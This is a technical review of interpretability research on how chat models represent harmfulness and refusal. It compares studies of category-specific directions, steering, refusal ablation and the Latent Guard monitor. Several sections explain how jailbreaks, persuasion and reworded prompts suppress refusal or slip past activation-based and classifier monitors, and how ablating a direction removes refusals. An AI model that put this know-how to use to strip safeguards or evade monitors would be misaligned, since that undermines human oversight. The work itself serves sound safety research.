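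The order of the 11 categories was very similar across models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.97, and swapping five would lower it to 0.95.

This consistency makes it unlikely that the order is noise. It is weaker evidence that the models divide up harm in the same way, because the prompts for each category followed the same design for every model. If the hate pairs differ more in tone than the malware pairs, that difference could produce the same order in all three models. The team repeated the experiments with another 100 Alpaca requests and got consistent results, but did not replace the pairs used to compute the directions.

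Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the meaning of the category, reasoning that topic alone should not make an everyday request look harmful. This is less convincing for adult content and hate, because usage policies restrict the content itself. Adding the adult content residual to a request for a recipe might make the model represent it as a request for pornography and classify it as it would any other such request. A residual from sexually explicit pairs that differ only in consent would better test whether the model has a separate signal for sexual harm.

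As in Pace and colleagues' study, the result also depends on which categories go into the general direction. Suppose a model represents wrongdoing, such as malware and fraud, along one dimension and offensive content, such as hate and pornography, along another. Either is enough for it to judge a request harmful. If nine categories have the direction (1, 0) and two have (0, 1), the general direction is proportional to (9, 2). The residuals, scaled to length 1, are then:

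| Category | Direction | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | (1, 0) | (0.22, −0.98) |
| Hate | (0, 1) | (−0.22, 0.98) |

Steering with the hate residual adds a lot of offensive content and removes a little wrongdoing, while steering with the malware residual adds a little wrongdoing and removes a lot of offensive content. Hate would therefore seem to have its own harm signal and malware would not, even though the model represents both equally strongly. This difference arises only because most of the pool used to compute the general direction resembles malware. Recomputing that direction from different mixtures of categories would show how much the mixture affects the residuals in the real models.

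These models may still recognise malware as harmful despite its weak residual, because the general direction may already contain most of what makes a malware request look harmful. If so, a monitor that uses only the general direction might work well for malware but miss more of the signal for hate.

### How strongly the team steered

The team chose a steering strength of 0.25 for Gemma and Llama because it had a clear effect while the output stayed coherent. Qwen hardly changed at that strength, so they used 0.6. Effect sizes therefore can't be compared between models, although the order of the categories within each model still can be.

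Even a steering strength of 0.25 may be a large intervention, because the team applied it at every layer and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the vectors kept a similar length and direction across layers, four layers of steering would add up to the full length of the general harm direction, which is the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts. A category's own residual may normally be much shorter.

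Strong steering can change a model's answer without reproducing what the model normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that made models perform simple language tasks. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations in a Llama model, and 77 times in a Qwen model. At their natural size, they had little effect. The Llama model responded mainly to the vector for the task, whereas the Qwen model also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length.

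Steering with random directions of the same length would test whether the "Certainly" answers depend on the particular residual, but Park and colleagues used this control only in their third experiment. The five categories with little effect partly make up for the missing control, since their residuals had the same length at each layer and rarely changed the answer. Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector had a negligible effect on traits such as formality. However, they added vectors of length 1 at a single layer, so their result may not hold for much stronger steering throughout the model.

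### Residuals that cause refusals

In the second experiment, the team gave the models the harmless requests directly. They added each residual to the tokens of the request and the template after it, then counted how many requests the models now refused.

Some residuals caused refusals, but which ones did so varied more across models. The rank correlations between models were 0.80 for Gemma and Llama, 0.75 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 for Llama and Qwen. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

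Within each model, residuals that made requests look more harmful usually caused more refusals as well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Two categories in Qwen did not follow this pattern:

| Residual added to Qwen | Increase in "Certainly" answers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

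These percentages correspond to 60, 1, 5 and 7 requests out of 99. The hate residual clearly had very different effects on the two measures. The evidence that the illegal activity residual caused more refusals than the hate residual is much weaker, because it rests on a difference of six requests.

The hate result supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, since Qwen could judge a request harmful and still answer it. Real hateful requests contain both the residual and the general harm component, and Qwen refused the ones the team kept for computing its directions. The general component may therefore contribute something necessary for refusal. But the two experiments differed in where the team added the residual and in the task they gave the model, which may partly explain the contrast.

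The team's method of counting refusals adds further uncertainty. Any reply containing one of 10 strings, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against", counted as a refusal, which can misclassify ordinary answers. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical reply that opens with sympathy for the user's discomfort and then offers advice. A financial answer that advises against a risky investment would also count as a refusal, even if it fully explains why.

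String matching can also miss refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using it on harmless prompts on the grounds that it is reproducible and that earlier researchers had validated it against human labels. But in a Gemma base model, which had not learned the standard refusal phrases, string matching found refusals in 0.4% of cases, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 found them in 3.2%. Steering could also make a chat model refuse without using the standard phrases. If Qwen responded to the hate residual with a lecture about respect, for example, the 1.0% figure would be too low.

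### Why a perpendicular direction can raise general harm later

A residual has no component along the general harm direction at the layer where Park and colleagues computed it. In their third experiment, they tested whether this remained true at later layers. They added a residual at one layer, only at the last request token, and measured the cosine between the activation and the general harm direction at every later layer. They scaled the added vector to 20%, 40% or 60% of the activation's length.

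Steering with most residuals raised this cosine more than steering with random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm at the steered layer. The effect typically peaked when the team steered at middle or later layers, and grew with steering strength.

The random directions are an important control because any large perpendicular push makes the activation longer, which brings its cosine with general harm closer to zero. Suppose a harmless request has a cosine of −0.3 with general harm. A push 60% as long as the activation, at right angles to both the activation and general harm, changes the cosine to about −0.26. This looks like a small increase in harm, even though the push has no component along general harm.

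A simple example shows how a later layer can produce a real increase. Let the first coordinate represent general harm, and let a harmless request have the activation (0, 0, 1). Adding half of the residual (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0.5, 1), which still has a cosine of 0 with general harm. Suppose the next layer adds the positive part of the second coordinate to the first:

(0, 0.5, 1) → (0.5, 0.5, 1)

The cosine with general harm is now 0.5 / √1.5, or about 0.41. Without steering, the same layer leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged. In a real model, the second coordinate might represent hateful content, and the layer might have learned to treat hateful content as harmful.

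The general harm direction can also rotate between layers. If it is (1, 0, 0) at one layer and (0.96, 0.28, 0) at a later one, the residual (0, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0 with the first and 0.28 with the second. The cosine would then rise even if the layers in between left the residual unchanged.

Rotation alone does not easily explain why most residuals had a positive effect. The general direction is roughly the average of the 11 category directions, so the unscaled residuals roughly sum to zero. If later layers acted linearly, the residuals' effects along the general direction would cancel too, and some residuals would lower general harm to balance those that raised it. The result suggests a non-linear step like the one in the example. This argument is only approximate, because the team computed the general direction from a separate set of pairs and measured cosines instead of lengths.

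Studies of refusal have found similar interactions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the one found by difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal and several smaller perpendicular ones for features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions could strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

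Perpendicular directions can have different effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to improve reasoning. Two further vectors, constrained during training to be perpendicular to the original, did not perform as well.

Park and colleagues relate their result to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which shows that a later classifier's predictions can reveal information that a linear method has erased. Suppose harmful requests have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a classifier with one class for each point can identify every point, and its prediction then reveals whether the request is harmful. Similarly, after the general direction is removed, a model might recover harmfulness by first identifying the type of request.

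The third experiment suggests another explanation for the first. The hate residual may make a request look harmful because later layers convert it into general harm. The model would then have one shared harm signal with several category-specific inputs, and no separate judgement for each category. Alternatively, the residual may affect the answer without going through general harm. One could test this by adding the hate residual and ablating the general harm direction at every later layer. If the model still answered "Certainly", the residual would not need general harm to affect the answer.

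### Fitting the shared and specific parts together

Park and colleagues computed the general direction and then subtracted it from each category direction. If the general direction is slightly wrong, some shared harm stays in the residuals. For example, suppose the true shared direction is (1, 0) but the estimate is (0.96, 0.28). A category direction of (10, 0), which contains only shared harm, leaves a residual of about (0.78, −2.69). Scaled to length 1, the residual is (0.28, −0.96), so steering with it would still add some shared harm.

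*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) describes a method that fits a shared direction and perpendicular residuals together. Its refusal experiment used one residual for direct requests and another for requests disguised by role-play or similar means, so the residuals represented prompt style rather than harm category. On 400 prompts from a new dataset, the shared direction alone classified harmfulness with 79.7% accuracy in Gemma 2B. Adding the residuals reduced accuracy to 64.7% but made steering the model's behaviour slightly more effective.

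In the same test, a two-step method similar to Park and colleagues' reached only 65.9% with its shared direction. However, Karlekar and colleagues had deliberately trained on data where 95% of harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were direct, so a pooled direction could easily capture style instead of harm. Park and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in every category, which should make their method less vulnerable to this problem.

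Karlekar and colleagues also studied toxic statements about different groups of people and computed a residual for each group. They tested the shared direction on five groups absent from training, in three combinations of model and layer. It was the most accurate method in 11 of the 15 cases. This suggests that at least part of the signal for hateful content is shared across the groups it targets, although the study used models without chat training.

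Their swap test could show more directly whether a category's residual carries a harm signal for that category. They replace each example's residual with another group's and measure how much accuracy falls. In artificial data, swapping made almost no difference when only the shared direction determined the label, but accuracy fell sharply when each group had its own conflicting direction.

One could separate malware requests from matched harmless computing requests using the general direction plus the malware residual, then repeat the test with the hate residual instead. A large fall in accuracy would show that the malware residual helps to recognise harmful malware requests. Park and colleagues' experiments could miss such a signal because they added the malware residual only to everyday requests, most of them unrelated to computing.

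## Whether refusal also differs by category

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less between harm categories than harmfulness directions do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and typical cosines between them were only 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the low cosines involve the several kinds of refusal that have nothing to do with harm, so this result may not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding.

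### Eleven kinds of refusal

The team took requests from four datasets and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

| Reason for refusing | Kinds of request |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | harmful requests in general (WildGuardMix); requests with safety concerns (CoCoNot); hate speech, crime assistance, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice (SorryBench) |
| The model lacks the ability | "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person; unsupported requests, such as transcribing a recording (both CoCoNot) |
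| The request is unclear | incomplete requests; indeterminate requests (both CoCoNot) |
| Over-refusal | requests from XSTest |

Each direction was a difference in means between 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the team read each direction at a template token just before the answer. Ten directions used harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, while the XSTest direction used XSTest's own. The paper presents XSTest as a case of over-refusal, but its appendix describes a contrast between unsafe XSTest prompts and safe ones that resemble them, so the XSTest direction is more like another harm direction.

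The published cosines are for Gemma:

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime assistance | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Hate speech and unqualified advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and unsupported requests | 0.50 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General harmful requests and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

The directions for the four SorryBench kinds have an average cosine of 0.81 with one another and 0.48 with the directions for the four kinds that concern ability or clarity. The SorryBench prompts' shared dataset does not explain this difference, because CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the SorryBench directions (average cosine 0.85) than to the other CoCoNot directions (0.64).

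Sampling error is also small. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from different prompts of the same kind, the average cosine was about 0.97 or higher. The directions for hate speech and crime assistance therefore differ slightly.

### Why different directions steer alike

Joad and colleagues steered each model along all 11 directions and gave it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Without steering, the model refused half of the requests in each group. At the strength used for the main Gemma results, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of the requests in each group. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob for refusal.

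This conclusion is partly a result of steering so strongly, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Gemma's results at lower strengths show more variation:

| Direction added | Harmful / harmless requests refused at strength 30 | At strength 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |
| Unsupported requests | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Hate speech | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
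| Crime assistance | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |

The directions for hate speech and crime assistance are almost indistinguishable here. Those for incomplete and unsupported requests must be applied more strongly to cause as many refusals of harmless requests. Since refusals of harmful requests are already near their maximum, the results don't show clearly whether some directions offer a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, or are just weaker.

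A simple model shows how directions with a cosine of only 0.5 can have similar effects. Suppose each refusal direction is the sum of a shared part s and a part of its own, uₖ:

dₖ = s + uₖ

If the uₖ are equally long and at right angles to s and to each other, the cosine between any two directions is:

cos(dⱼ, dₖ) = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖u‖²)

A cosine of 0.5 means that the shared part and the separate part are equally long. Adding any of these directions then moves the activation equally far along s, so all of them can cause refusals. The separate part can still affect what the model says. At a cosine of 0.92, as for hate speech and crime, the separate part is only about 30% as long as the shared part.

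The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. When asked how to steal from an elderly woman, a model steered along the unsupported direction replied that it could not steal because it had no body. A language model sorted 25 replies per direction by the reason given. Gemma cited its own limits in every reply under the humanizing and unsupported directions, and treated the request as unclear in 76% of replies under the incomplete direction. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Qwen, 60% of replies under the incomplete direction were not refusals.

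The four SorryBench directions mostly produced the same kind of reason in all three models: the reason given in 72% to 100% of replies was that the request was harmful, illegal or unethical. The replies also differed in finer ways, such as a disclaimer about not being a lawyer under the unqualified-advice direction, but the five reply types were too broad to measure these differences. The finding that direction changes the style of refusal therefore applies mainly to the non-safety kinds.

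Differences in topic, such as between missing files and crime, could also have caused the change in style. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping their topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's ability, steering with the resulting direction produced 26 refusals out of 50 that cited ability, compared with six without steering. Two other rewrites of safety prompts did not have this effect, perhaps because the model still represented the requests as harmful.

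### What survives removal of the safety direction

Refusals don't all seem to depend on one direction. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts in Gemma, then tested the model on 47 requests of each kind that it had previously refused. It no longer refused any of the requests for hate speech, crime assistance or inappropriate content, but it still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% of humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported ones. Because more than half of these non-safety refusals disappeared too, they seem to share a component with safety refusals but also depend on something else.

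The results for the other two models were less uniform. Qwen refused only 15% of the incomplete requests and Llama 11%, but Llama still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests. The team selected these requests based on Gemma's refusals and did not report how many Qwen and Llama refused beforehand, so the size of the reduction in those two models is unknown.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B between ordinary safety refusals and refusals caused by an instruction to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. One direction was enough to cause or suppress safety refusals, and adding more directions hardly helped. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop the instructed refusals. Similarly, after Arditi and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusal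 direction, the model still largely followed a system prompt against harmful content.

The same study found that even five directions extracted from general refusals could not reliably control refusal. This is weaker evidence that such refusals are complex, because the team extracted the safety directions at the end of the prompt but the general ones at the end of a completed reply. The general directions may therefore represent that the model has just refused, which would make them of little use for changing whether it refuses.

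Joad and colleagues also ablated each of their 11 directions in turn and counted how many refusals stopped across a pool of all 11 kinds. They compared these with directions from other selections of prompts:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime assistance | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| WildGuardMix harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
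| WildGuardMix, curated selection | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The team interprets the poor results for single kinds of refusal as evidence that refusal has several components. But removing the hate speech direction stopped only one of Gemma's 227 refusals. The pool included hate speech, so the direction failed on its own category as well as on the others. The two WildGuardMix directions also had very different effects, even though each came from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset. The choice of prompts seems to matter at least as much as the kind of refusal.

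The evidence for a shared core has a similar problem. In the main results, a direction computed from a mix of all 11 kinds stops 70% to 87% of refusals, but the appendix reports an average of only 35% to 46% for an even mix. The higher figures match those for other ways of selecting the data, and Qwen's higher figure matches the one for the curated selection from WildGuardMix alone.

A direction that contains unrelated differences between prompts can work well for steering but poorly for ablation. Suppose the first coordinate controls refusal and the second represents sentence form. Adding the direction (1, 1) raises the first coordinate, even though it also raises the second. Ablating that direction from a harmful request at (4, 0) gives (2, −2), which leaves half of the refusal signal. This could explain why all 11 directions caused refusals when added, while most stopped few refusals when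 removed.

### Why refusal looked more uniform to Zhao and colleagues

Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the two studies included different kinds of refusal. Zhao and colleagues compared risk categories, whereas Joad and colleagues also included requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. In Joad and colleagues' results, the average cosine similarity is 0.81 among the SorryBench kinds alone, compared with a typical 0.4 to 0.6 across the full set.

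Sharing a set of harmless prompts makes directions more alike, so it cannot explain why Joad and colleagues found more variation, but it may explain part of the high agreement between harm types. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, each computed with harmless prompts from its own dataset, had a cosine similarity of only 0.63, even though both contrast broad sets of harmful and harmless requests. This comparison is imperfect because XSTest's harmless prompts were written to sound alarming. Recomputing the hate speech and crime assistance directions with harmless prompts matched to each category would show how much of their 0.92 similarity comes from the shared set.

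Token position is also an unlikely explanation, since both teams measured refusal in the template just before the answer. That position may have raised the cosines in both studies, because activations there occupy few dimensions. A remaining difference is that the published cosines come from Gemma 2, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

A small experiment posted on LessWrong, *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, found much lower cosines between harm types. It used Llama 2 7B, with 20 harmful and 20 harmless handwritten prompts in each of five domains:

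| | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cybercrime | | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | | | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Privacy | | | | 0.76 |

The domains form two groups: weapons and cybercrime, and self-harm, privacy and fraud. Why refusals about self-harm resemble those about fraud so closely is unclear. The grouping may reflect the choice of layer, because the experiment took each direction from the layer where it worked best, which ranged from 10 to 12. If the two groups came from different layers, the difference in depth alone could lower every cosine between them.

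The post also reports that one principal component explains about 57% of the variance among the five directions. It suggests that this component is a core refusal direction, but it is probably the contrast between the two groups. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes whatever the directions have in common. If the directions are equally long, the published cosine similarities imply that the contrast accounts for 57% of the variance.

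In an earlier part of the experiment, ablating a direction derived from safety-related requests made the model answer such requests, but it still declined to reveal its hidden instructions. This agrees with the other evidence that non-safety refusals can persist after such an ablation. The experiment did not include this test across the five harm domains, so the low cosine similarities do not show that the model refuses weapons and fraud requests through different mechanisms.

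Harm types may still differ in more than wording, since some of Park and colleagues' category residuals caused refusals and others hardly did.

### Sparse features and harm types

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind the refusal directions. For each kind of refusal, they scored every feature by how much more often it was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones:

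Δ = (share of refused requests that activate it) − (share of answered requests that activate it)

The researchers kept the 1,000 highest-scoring of Gemma's 16,384 features for each kind. At layer 20, all 11 lists shared 893 features, while random lists of the same length would share almost none. They describe these as a shared core of refusal features. Some of the remaining features are specialised, such as one for anonymous threats and another for transcribing audio.

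The size of the core may be misleading. An autoencoder activates few features at any one token. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) lists settings of 42 to 77 active features for a smaller Gemma model, depending on the layer. If fewer than 1,000 features had a positive score, the rest of each list would be features tied at zero, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same ones on every list. The core's nearly constant size in three layers (878, 893 and 882 features) would fit this explanation. Counting the features with positive scores would show whether it is correct.

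The meaning of individual features is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label features from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 described one feature as a response to malware and doxxing requests when shown crime prompts, but as a response to requests to translate attached media when shown unsupported requests. The feature may represent something broader that both kinds of request share, or the label may mostly describe the prompts GPT-4 was shown.

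Prakash and colleagues started with features whose removal made a model answer harmful requests, which is causal evidence that the features matter for refusal. They assigned each Llama 3.1 8B feature to every CoCoNot harm type whose prompts activated it. Most features responded to "Dangerous or Sensitive Topics", and often to other types too, such as privacy violations or false information.

This suggests that refusal features are often shared between harm types, but the assignment is loose because any non-zero activation counts. Three annotators also labelled a sample of features after reading their descriptions and the text that activated them most. Their majority labels matched the activation-based ones only 13.42% of the time. The sample included both causal and randomly chosen features. The low agreement shows that the activation-based labels are a poor guide to what a feature represents,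 but category-specific features could still exist.

The same study found backup features that became active only after other features were removed. A researcher who removed one feature for hate speech and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the feature had no role in refusing hate speech.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that some narrow features matter more to refusal than broad ones. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In Gemma 2 2B, they switched off one feature at a time and measured the share of previously refused requests that the model then answered. This share was 85.2% for a feature that responds to requests for confidential information, 82.4% for one that responds to short commands to do something harmful, and 49.0% for the broadest feature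 they interpreted, which responds to nearly every kind of harm.

Their explanation is that no other feature covers a specialised feature's range, whereas several others overlap with a broad one. But they tested each feature only on requests that activated it, so the high score for confidential information applies to a small part of all harmful requests. The comparison covers ten features, and elsewhere the paper gives 81% as the highest value for this model. The feature for short commands is specialised by sentence form rather than by type of harm.

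### Whether category-specific steering helps

A developer may want to restrict some kinds of content and allow others. A character in a crime game, for example, might need to discuss robbery but avoid sexual content. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) computed a separate steering vector for each harm category by subtracting the average activation on harmful text from the average on harmless text. They aimed to make the model give a safe answer on the same topic instead of refusing.

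They tested three CatQA categories, using two kinds of harmless text. One consisted of harmless counterparts that GPT-4 wrote for each category, and the other of general Alpaca instructions. In Llama 3 8B, both eliminated unsafe answers in the best settings, but their effects on coherence differed. A reward model typically scored coherence from 0 to 4:

| Category | Unsafe answers | Coherence with category counterparts | Coherence with Alpaca |
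|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 2.45 → 1.44 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 2.97 → 1.87 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Llama 2 7B showed a larger difference in safety. Unsafe answers fell from 80% to 65% for hate and to 55% for physical harm with category counterparts, but fell to zero for both with Alpaca.

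These results do not suggest that the benefit comes from isolating each category. Using harmless counterparts should remove more of the topic and leave more of the harm, yet the general instructions worked better. A vector computed with Alpaca also contains every other difference between Alpaca and CatQA, so it may push the model away from harmful questions of all kinds. Ghosh and colleagues mainly compared their method with unsteered models and two other steering methods. To show that using categories helps, they would need to compare each category's vector with one pooled over all categories. They would also need to test the adult content vector on questions about robbery, because it should not change the model's answers to those if it is to be useful in the crime game.

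Developers can also build categories into a model by training it to produce a different special token before each type of refusal. They can then make one type more or less frequent by changing the probability threshold for its token, without retraining the model. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to steering along category-specific refusal directions. Training with separate tokens encourages a model to represent refusal types separately, so finding such directions in it would not show that ordinary chat models have them, though this may not matter to a developer who can train the model.

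Steering can change one group of refusals while leaving others largely intact. The clearest example is *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), which removed an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's refusals on politically sensitive topics while the model remained safe on JailbreakBench. Political refusals may be unusually easy to separate, however, because the requests need not be harmful. The refusal directions for hate speech and crime assistance have a cosine similarity of 0.92 in Gemma, so it would probably be harder to remove refusals of one without weakening refusals of the other.

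## Jailbreaks that leave harm recognition intact

Zhao and colleagues concluded that certain jailbreaks stop a model from refusing a harmful request while the model still represents the request as harmful. A jailbreak could also work by making the request look harmless to the model. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that models "internally identify" jailbroken prompts as harmful while deciding not to refuse them. If so, a developer could detect such a jailbreak from the model's internal representation of harmfulness, even when the model complies.

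### Harmfulness and refusal scores under attack

Zhao and colleagues tested three types of attack: adversarial suffixes, persuasion, and prompt templates that surround the request with fixed text. They gave each jailbreak prompt the same two scores as ordinary requests. Each score measures how much closer the prompt's hidden state is to those of refused harmful requests than to those of accepted harmless ones. The harmfulness score uses the hidden state at the last token of the request, and the refusal score uses the one at the last token of the prompt.

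Refusal scores were negative overall for the jailbreak prompts, but harmfulness scores stayed high for some of them. For example, a jailbreak prompt would have a harmfulness score of 0.05 if its cosine similarity at the end of the request were 0.50 with the harmful cluster and 0.45 with the harmless one. If those similarities were 0.40 and 0.48 at the end of the prompt, its refusal score would be −0.08. *HARC* (2026) similarly reports that persona attacks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact.

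Both scores are relative, so an activation can score 0.05 even when it is far from both clusters, for example with cosines of 0.31 and 0.26. This could easily happen with jailbreak prompts, which are often longer and stranger than the plain requests that define the clusters. They may also end in different tokens, and Chang and colleagues found that the final tokens can dominate a harmfulness reading.

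### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, averages the harmfulness score over all layers and flags a prompt if the average is zero or higher. It needs only about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

With Qwen2, Latent Guard flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts, all of which were harmful, while the separate classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. The prompts that Latent Guard flagged lay closer to the harmful cluster, which is the most concrete evidence from this work that persuasion can leave the harmfulness signal in place.

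But a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on this test. The test also needs harmless requests surrounded by the same unusual text, to show whether a high score reflects the harmful request or the text around it.

### Where Latent Guard does worse

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran that comparison on 15 chat models. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, all rewritten with jailbreak tactics:

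| Detector | Disguised harmful requests missed | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard in Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 79% |
| Latent Guard in Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 56% |
| Latent Guard in Llama 3 8B | 58% | 36% |
| Latent Guard in Qwen3 32B | 80% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 7% |

Latent Guard was only slightly better than chance on these jailbreaks. Its false positive and false negative rates added up to between 78% and 96% in every model, compared with 100% for a detector that flags prompts at random. Gemma's harmfulness score was positive for 89% of the harmful prompts, but it was positive nearly as often when the disguised request was harmless, so the 89% is weak evidence that Gemma recognises the harm.

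The team also built a larger test of 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones used slang, misspellings, persuasive framing or jailbreak tactics, and some harmless ones contained alarming words. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%:

| Detector | Median AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
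| Latent Guard | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe at the last request token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard moved to the last prompt token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

Latent Guard ranked prompts worse than the word-count classifier in every model. The classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class and Latent Guard on 100, but training Latent Guard on 2,000 per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. On ordinary test prompts, activation-based detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the weakness appears only when the wording changes.

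Persuasion caused Latent Guard particular trouble, lowering its AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the model, and more training examples did not help. The 75% result, which seems to contradict this, depends on where each detector's threshold lies. In Mishra and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasion-framed requests well, but it flagged only 11% of those whose plain versions it had flagged, because their scores had fallen below its threshold. Its 17.8% in the earlier comparison may therefore understate how much it could detect with a better threshold.

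Latent Guard can also flag a harmless prompt because it contains an alarming word. In one test prompt, the user asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it as harmful at the end of the request.

Moving Latent Guard to the last prompt token improves detection, but the detector then mostly reads the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues established this with requests on which two models disagreed. Let π_A be the AUROC with which model A's score predicts A's own refusals on those requests, and π_B the same for model B. Their statistic is:

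Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models assign the same scores, the scores cannot follow both models' decisions, so a π_A of 0.7 means a π_B of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each model's score perfectly follows its own refusals, Π is 1. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the last request token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. These results, from many more models, support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions. There is a trade-off for monitoring, because the reading at the last request token depended less on the model's decision but was the weaker detector.

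Some information about harm survives these attacks even where Latent Guard detects it poorly, and a better reading method recovers more of it. Persuasive framing barely reduced the performance of a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class, and the probe ranked persuasion-framed requests better than a comparable classifier that used only the text. With a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts, the probe flagged 72% of the persuasion prompts and 79% of the other jailbreaks that the models had answered. It was only partly selective, since it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts.

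### Answers that are not really compliance

To show that a model recognises harm but complies anyway, a study must also show that it complied. Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts. These replies had been counted as answers only because they contained no standard refusal phrase. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Some supposed cases of models complying despite recognising harm are therefore refusals.

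The same problem affects some of the original clustering evidence. According to Mishra and colleagues, for the analysis at the last request token, Zhao's team labelled requests using replies generated without the template tokens that follow the request. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with 18 models, deleting these tokens mostly made the replies less coherent. In Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests labelled "accepted" rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

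### Matched requests inside roleplay

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, provide stronger evidence that a harm signal can persist when a model actually complies. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, matching topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both versions in the same four roleplay prompts. Subtracting the average activation of the harmless versions from that of the harmful ones cancels whatever the roleplay adds to both. Latent Guard lacks this control because it compares a disguised request with plain ones.

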